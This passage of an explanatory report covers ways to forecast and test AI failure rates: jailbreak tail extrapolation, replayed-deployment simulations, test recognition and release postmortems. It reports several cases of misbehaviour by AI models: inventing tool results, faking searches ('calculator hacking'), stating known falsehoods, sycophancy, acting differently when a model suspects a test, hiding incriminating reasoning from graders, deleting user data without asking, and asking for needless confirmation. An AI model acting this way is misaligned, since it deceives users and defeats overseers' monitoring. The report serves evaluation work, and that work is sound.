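where C and s are constants that the tester estimates from the evaluation. In an invented set of 1,000 queries, suppose that one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 10^−6 and one in 1,000 exceeds 10^−4. When n grew tenfold, the exponent shrank from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although nothing in the test came near that.

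The procedure transforms each probability p to −log(−log p), then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The line is expected because of extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this scale.

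Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line fitted to the tail. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

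They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is likely to get a harmful answer. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 percent.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because researchers can read that probability directly from the model. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked each for a telltale keyword. The forecasts in that experiment were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

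The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, which isn't true when attackers learn from failed attempts. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so one odd query can change its slope. Jones and colleagues never checked it beyond a thousandfold increase in queries. They expect it to hold for billions, and they may be right, but generating enough data to check would be too expensive. The forecast also doesn't cover how many people will make such requests.

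### Replaying real conversations

For failures common enough to count, testers can avoid guessing what users will ask by using what they have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI. Their deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything in the conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and delete the rest.
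2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real service.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

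The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users react to the new model and how the model responds in turn. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned what the model wrote, such as hateful content or replies that reinforce a user's delusions, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

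GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, did the grading both before and after release. Agreement between forecast and outcome therefore doesn't show that the rates are right. If the grader missed half of all lies both times, the forecast would look just as accurate.

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses these later forecasts. For earlier models, the team already knew the outcomes when they ran the simulation.

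### How the forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One uses "challenging prompts", real conversations that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the old and new models had both scored zero on those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and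 the challenging prompts 9 times, about what chance would give.

The forecast rates also correlated closely with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases). This is weak evidence that the forecasts were good, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

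The formal comparison with the predecessor's rates also came out badly for the simulation. If graders flag K of N replies, the score of a forecast p is

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

This score is lower when the observed count would be less surprising if p were the true rate. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average (p-value 0.66), so the study does not support the claim that simulating a deployment predicts better than assuming no change. A few rows from the results, in flagged replies per 100,000, show how this happened.

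| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts the model has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on false claims about tools (first row), which became three times as common, almost exactly as predicted. It did worst on calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate. The 2.5-fold error on false facts worsened the simulation's score even more, because the scoring rule gives more weight to common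 behaviours.

Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation's estimate was closer than the previous model's rate in 8 cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) emphasises this group because large changes matter most for a release decision. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much, and assuming no change will inevitably do badly in a group selected for having changed. Among the other nine behaviours, the simulation was closer in only 3. A developer can still use the simulation to warn of large changes, but when it shows only a small difference, the previous model's rate is probably the better forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the simulation's 92 percent success rate at predicting the direction of change, but omits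 the comparison with the previous model's rates.

The advantage over challenging prompts depends on the version of the analysis. The pre-release forecasts gave p = 0.13, and the updated ones gave 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found a mistake in how they had calculated the challenging-prompts forecasts, and correcting it brought the figure to 0.047. They also corrected a copying error that had favoured the simulation in the comparison with GPT-5.2. They report both corrections and don't count the final 0.047 as a confirmed result.

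### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from real service, or because people ask the new model different things from what they asked the old one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that simulation and the real rate comes from the environment, since model and prefixes are the same. Any gap between simulations on GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the prefixes. The two ratios multiply:

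forecast / real rate = (environment ratio) × (prefix ratio)

If the environment halves the apparent rate of some behaviour and the old prefixes double it, the forecast comes out exactly right by luck.

The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for running the model differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since replaced it. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask. But the result comes from successive versions of a similar product, and the old prefixes may be a much poorer guide if a new model lets people do things they couldn't do before.

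A developer can also measure the environment error before release by simulating the model already in service, as OpenAI did for its GPT-5.6 system card. Simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. It predicted, among other changes, a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. The significance threshold was 10 percent, with no correction for testing many behaviours at once, so one or two of every 20 unchanged behaviours might still have appeared to change.

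Few forecasts have been checked against results. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI made forecasts by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI says it then changed its simulation so much that it could no longer check them fairly. To learn how far to trust its forecasts, a developer has to keep the old measuring procedure running until it can compare them with what happened after release.

### How old the conversations can be

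The forecast for GPT-5.4 used replayed conversations from 11 December to 31 January, so the newest were almost six weeks old when the measurement of real use began on 12 March. The team had chosen a long window hoping to smooth out seasonal variation, but later analysis made them doubt that choice. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. A change of model mattered more only for the most variable kinds. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' behaviour can't fully explain the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues cautiously conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best ones to replay.

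### Failures too rare for a simulation

OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a million replies a day, each kind of failure below that limit could still occur up to five times a day. The dangerous advice about combining two medicines, at one conversation in 200,000, would be right at the limit.

The limit is higher for behaviours that nobody has thought of, because an automated search needs several examples before it can detect a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour is reasonably sure to appear ten times if it appears 20 times on average, which in their sample of about 700,000 conversations is a rate of 0.003 percent, or one in 35,000. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. When the team ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1,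 it found calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. This was the only new behaviour the team could test the search on, and it was fairly common.

For rarer failures, testers can oversample risky conversations and correct for this when they calculate the rate. They can also use Jones and colleagues' extrapolation or targeted searches, but neither gives as direct an estimate.

### Models that recognise tests

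A forecast from a test assumes that the model behaves in service as it did in the test. If the model can tell the two apart, that may be false. Let a be the share of trials that the model recognises as tests, r₁ its failure rate when it does and r₀ its failure rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is

a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀

Suppose a model deceives users in 0.1 percent of replies when it classifies its situation as a test and in 1 percent when it doesn't. If it always recognises a particular test, that test will measure a rate of 0.1 percent. If it misclassifies real use as a test 5 percent of the time, the rate after release will be 0.96 percent, almost ten times as high. Running more trials of the same test doesn't reduce this error.

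Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable various tests were by showing GPT-5.2 finished conversations and asking whether each came from a test. It answered yes for at least 98.9 percent of conversations in every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing homework.

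A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it. They found such thoughts in 62 to 76 percent of runs in the alignment tests, 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.08 percent of simulated ones. Another model judged that these thoughts affected decisions far more often in the alignment tests than in the simulation.

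The bias can go either way. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast will be too low. But OpenAI's later work, described earlier, found that some test-aware models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, which would make the forecast too high. A developer therefore can't correct the result of a recognisable test by always adjusting it upwards.

Replayed conversations seem to remove most of the problem, but these measurements have gaps. Searching the model's reasoning finds only what the model writes down. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, that model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which would also make misconduct harder for graders to spot. Simulated conversations also differ from real ones. A commenter on a forum post, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*,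 suggests that tool errors and other surprises prompt models to mention being tested, and that models do this less often in simulations because fewer surprises happen there.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is straightforward when the reply is only text. Replaying a coding agent's task is harder because the agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times. Those files have since changed, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

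Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original agent's record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model then saw a real and a simulated run side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time when the second model had none of these resources, and 49.5 percent when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

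For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 42 percent, with Sol itself as the judge. The simulation may have been less realistic, or the newer model may be better at recognising simulated runs. Either way, realistic-looking runs don't guarantee accurate failure rates. Comparing simulated rates with real ones gives more direct evidence. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to simulate its own work as a coding agent, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored how its own staff used the model.

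### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's researchers made these comparisons on the company's own models, using its own graders, and outsiders can't repeat them because the conversations are private. Outsiders can run the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants agreed to publication in return for free use of older ChatGPT models.

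Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly ranked two models by how often they misbehaved about 64 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than chance, so an auditor shouldn't rank two similar models on that evidence alone. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

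Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models they had in common, this ranking almost perfectly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Everyday chats, many of them only a message or two long, seem unlikely to reveal which models are prone to sabotage or deception. Sheahan and Carroll think both methods may mostly detect ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty.

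WildChat works worst for the behaviours closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these behaviours as for the others. Few people in 2023 asked chatbots to carry out long tasks with tools, so WildChat contains few of the situations in which these failures arise.

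## Testing the changes that cause sudden drops

A model's failure rate can suddenly rise above the rate measured before release if engineers later change the model, its standing instructions, a default setting or the servers it runs on. Engineers can test each of these changes before it reaches users.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published detailed accounts of drops in quality that their tests had missed. In every case, the company had introduced the fault itself. Companies choose which failures to write up, so these accounts can't show what share of sudden drops follow a change. But they describe the tests the companies ran beforehand, which outsiders rarely learn about.

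### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Between August and early September 2025, some users got noticeably worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models. Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic's engineers normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, tried the system by hand, and gave the change to small groups of users.

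Starting on 5 August, 0.8 percent of requests to Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words and word fragments) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers raised that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so one user could get bad responses throughout a conversation while another noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

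Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still completes the task. Anthropic also admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. When complaints surged on 29 August, engineers didn't at first connect them with that day's traffic change. Sending ordinary short requests straight to the million-token servers would probably have exposed the problem. A simpler check, which doesn't require grading any answers, is to count the short requests reaching those servers, since there should be none.

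Corrupted output began on 25 August, after engineers misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. A benchmark that grades only the final answer can easily miss a stray word in the middle of a response. A script that looks for unexpected characters is better suited to finding one, and Anthropic has since added such tests to its release process.

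An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This bug made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

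Testers could have caught the compiler bug by comparing the shortcut with an exact calculation across many batch sizes and configurations. The two should agree on the most probable token, so any disagreement is a failure and nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. But testers would have to suspect the shortcut first, or routinely check every approximate calculation against an exact one. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. It couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It has since switched to the exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

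### How a small fault disappears in an average

Suppose that requests to the wrong servers failed 40 percent of the time instead of 20. Anthropic has not published failure rates, so these figures are invented. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall failure rate becomes

0.992 × 20 + 0.008 × 40 = 20.16 percent

To distinguish 20.16 percent from 20, testers must grade enough requests for the difference to stand out from chance. A standard approximation gives the number needed in each of two groups, one from before the change and one from after:

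n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 20 and 20.16 percent, testers need about 980,000 graded requests per group. If they test only the affected servers, where the rate rises from 20 to 40 percent, they need about 80 per group.

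| Share of requests affected | Overall failure rate | Graded requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 20.16% | 980,000 |
| 4% | 20.8% | 40,000 |
| 16% | 23.2% | 2,600 |
| 100% | 40% | 80 |

Halving the share of requests affected halves the difference between the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of that difference, testers must then grade roughly four times as many requests. On these figures, the misrouting was nearly impossible to see in an overall average in early August, but a moderately sized test would have detected it during the worst hour.

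Testers don't need to know in advance which servers are faulty, as long as the software records which server handled each request. About 10,000 ordinary requests will include 80 that went to the affected servers. Testers can then grade just those 80 and a similar number from the other servers.

Detecting a small increase in failures takes so many graded requests largely because 20 percent of requests fail anyway. If a fault produces something that never appears in normal replies, such as Thai characters in a reply about English grammar, one example is enough to reveal it. Suppose a fifth of the affected replies contain such a sign, which is 0.16 percent of all replies. By the rule of three, a script that scans 1,900 replies has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The fault also raises the overall failure rate by 0.16 points, an increase that took 980,000 graded requests to detect.

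### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests had therefore predicted that results would get worse, and Anthropic had judged the loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

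More accurate measurements of task performance might not have changed Anthropic's mind, because it also needed to know how users would weigh worse answers against shorter waits. Before deciding how large a loss of quality to accept, it could have given the new default to a small random group of users and asked them whether the shorter waits were worth it. Counting how many switched back would have been less informative, because people often leave defaults alone whether they like them or not. After the release, most users kept the medium setting even though the program showed them how to change it.

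The next change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. To make idle sessions cheaper to resume, engineers meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. The bug caused the software to delete it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

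The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests (checks on small pieces of code), end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated changes also made it hard to reproduce: an internal experiment, and a new way of displaying the model's thinking that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

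An automated test for this bug could start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour, send several more messages, and check that the last request still contained the reasoning from the messages just before it. Higher usage might also have revealed the bug, because the repeated deletions stopped the system from reusing stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

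After the incident, Anthropic had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that automated reviews will catch future bugs, because it involves only one bug, which engineers already knew about.

Finally, on 16 April Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 words in a final answer unless the task required more detail. The company had tested this instruction for several weeks without seeing any decline. When engineers investigated the complaints, they ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the standing instructions to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

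A loss of that size is easy to miss. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent in the share of successful tasks requires about 2,900 tasks per version. A test with 500 tasks would detect it only about one time in five. Running more evaluations, however, makes false alarms more likely. If engineers run 20 independent evaluations on an unchanged system, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show an apparently significant drop. Anthropic doesn't say how large the decisive evaluation was, but it showed the drop for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

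### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a failure lasting a few days could affect many people.

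OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used prepared prompts instead of live users, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users, and the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update.

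None of the evaluations in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The A/B test couldn't make up for this because it measured signals such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but sycophancy could have raised that approval.

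A better test would use cases in which a flattering answer differs from a good one. Testers could give the old and new models the same weak business plan, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If only the new model praises the plan much more when it is presented as the user's, the update has made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI said after the incident that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

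In a blog post, Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their concerns deserved. Their unease was still a good reason to wait a few days, collect the conversations that had bothered them and count how often each version of the model behaved that way. OpenAI has gone further and promised to block releases because of such impressions even when the A/B results look good.

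The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

### Changes made by a supplier

A company that builds software on someone else's model may not know when the supplier changes it. *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on the same prompts. Some of GPT-4's results improved a lot, and others got much worse.

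| Task | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code: ran as delivered and passed tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Opinion surveys: questions answered | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Questions that require combining several facts: correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent over the same period. The prompt told both models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, but in June it usually gave a one-word answer, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

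The study's first version tested GPT-4 only on primes, and the model's score fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a newsletter essay by Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), argues that the drop was not evidence of lost ability because GPT-4 was guessing both times. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the change in guess was enough to cause the drop on a test with only primes.

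The later version of the study added 500 composite numbers, and the table uses those results. The March model identified 70 percent of the composites correctly, so it wasn't calling everything prime. But about two thirds of the composite numbers in the sampled range end in 5 or an even digit. A rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 percent on such a test, the same as GPT-4 in March, so the score doesn't establish that the model could recognise primes. Chen and colleagues did read the model's working for eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound, which is some evidence that it could.

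The distinction between behaviour and ability matters to a company that uses the model mainly because the two need different repairs. Scientific American reports that the June version of GPT-4 began adding accurate descriptions to the code it wrote. A person can ignore them, but a program that tries to run the whole reply will fail, even if the model can program as well as before. A new prompt or a few lines of software to remove the extra text may fix a change in behaviour, whereas a loss of ability may require a different model. Testers can find out which has happened by trying several wordings of the prompt. If one restores the old score, the model still has the ability.

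Developers could use both the March and June models as dated versions. A customer who stays on a dated version can avoid unexpected changes to the weights until the supplier withdraws it, and can test the next version before switching. Dated versions don't protect against faults in the supplier's servers, such as Anthropic's in 2025. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become less capable. He thought the lack of release notes might be the more important problem, because developers can't build dependable software on a platform that changes without explanation.

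Even when a supplier reports a problem, its notice may not explain the cause. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a potential problem with GPT-6.1 Sol (not the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra). It listed three affected developer services but gave no cause. The next day, the outage tracker Pingoru's *Degraded Performace on ChatGPT Work* (2026) listed the incident as minor. Neither notice explains how OpenAI resolved the problem, so we can't tell whether an update, a server fault or something else caused it. A separate incident two weeks earlier, recorded in Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026), affected the same model in Codex and ChatGPT Work.

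In May 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). It applied a remedy after about eight hours and announced a full recovery the next day, but its notices did not identify the cause. Customers can run their own tests when a supplier reports a problem like this and again after it declares the problem solved.

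Nightly tests can miss faults that last only hours, because these can easily begin and end between one test and the next. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently gave incomplete or malformed replies for about 10.5 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* cites a count of 45 OpenAI incidents over 90 days, with a median length of just under two hours. Those incidents included outages and problems with minor features as well as poor answers.

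### A procedure for testing changes

Engineers should start with a regression suite, a fixed set of cases on which they compare the old and new versions after every change. The suite is as necessary for changes to prompts, defaults and traffic rules as it is for new models. The hospital could use old triage cases for which doctors have agreed on the right priority. With ten cases that the old version gets right, the suite would have about a 99 percent chance of exposing the Fahrenheit update, which made 40 percent of proposals wrong. The suite should also include a case for each past failure and simple checks on form, such as whether code runs.

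For smaller drops, engineers get more from the same tasks by comparing the two versions task by task. Suppose the success rate falls from 80 to 77 percent on 1,000 tasks. If these were two separate samples of tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose both versions attempted the same tasks, b = 50 of which succeeded before and fail now, while c = 20 failed before and succeed now. Then

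z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 30 / √70 ≈ 3.6

A z above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance, so this drop is probably real. But a language model's replies are partly random, so some tasks will change result even if nobody has changed the system. If this randomness raises the two counts to 150 and 120, z falls to 1.8 and the evidence is no longer convincing. Engineers can measure the noise by running the old version twice, and reduce it by running each task several times.

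Test requests should pass through the same software, settings, servers and chips as users' requests. A test on an engineer's own copy of the system can't reveal a routing fault, and debugging tools may hide a bug like the one in Anthropic's compiler. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic decided that more of its staff should use exactly the same build as the public. The tests should also include realistic sessions, some of them left idle and then resumed.

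Testers should then look at each part of the traffic separately. Suppose an operator runs four models on three kinds of chip, each with one group of servers for short requests and another for long ones, making 24 combinations. To detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent in any of them, testers need about 80 graded requests per combination from each version, or 1,920 per version. With 24 comparisons, though, they should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. A stricter threshold that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to 5 percent requires about 150 requests per combination, or roughly 3,700 per version, which is still far fewer than 980,000.

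If an update contains several changes, engineers should test the whole package, then retest it with each change removed in turn. Testing each change only by itself can miss harmful combinations. Suppose a chat model flatters users in 2 percent of replies. Any one of three changes, including training on user ratings, raises this to 3 percent, but all three together raise it to 15 percent. If removing the training on user ratings from the full package lowers the rate to 4 percent, the engineers know that most of the increase depends on that training.

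With ten changes, testing every combination would take 1,024 versions, while removing one change at a time takes ten besides the full package. This is easy when the changes are lines in a prompt. Changes to training may require ten more training runs, so a developer might remove only the changes it suspects most. The method can also fail to find a cause if either of two changes is enough to produce the failure, because removing only one makes no difference. Engineers then have to remove both.

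Once a change has passed these tests, the operator can begin a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users. If the model produces a million replies a day, a release to 1 percent of users covers 10,000 of them. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20 to 21 percent takes about 26,000 graded replies in each group, which the canary group produces in less than three days. Detecting the diluted rise to 20.16 percent would take 98 days, so a canary release can't replace separate tests of each part of the traffic.

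The operator should compare the canary group with users of the old version over the same days. A comparison with last week's figures could mislead, given the weekly swings that Williams and colleagues found. Repeated checks can also cause errors. If engineers test for a difference at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 19 percent, unless they use a stricter threshold.

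The length of the canary release should depend on which failures the engineers want to catch. An hour is too short to find a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity. Anthropic now plans to add waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. The operator also needs to keep measuring after everyone has the new version, because some faults affect too few users to appear in the canary group. The old version should stay ready to run throughout the release. OpenAI needed about a day to return all its users to the earlier GPT-4o, but an operator that finds the fault during a canary release has only a small share of users to move back.

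## Preparing for outside shocks and adapting opponents

Regression suites and canary releases catch faults that engineers or suppliers introduce, but some sudden failures start outside the system. In spring 2020, lockdowns changed the mix of hospital patients and the demand for electricity within days, while the models that hospitals and power companies relied on stayed the same. Criminals can make a fraud model fail suddenly by finding a kind of payment it never flags. Tests can't predict when either will happen, but they can show how the system would behave during a shock, or how much work an attacker would have to do to evade it.

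### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, scores inpatients and alerts staff when a score suggests sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that there were too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

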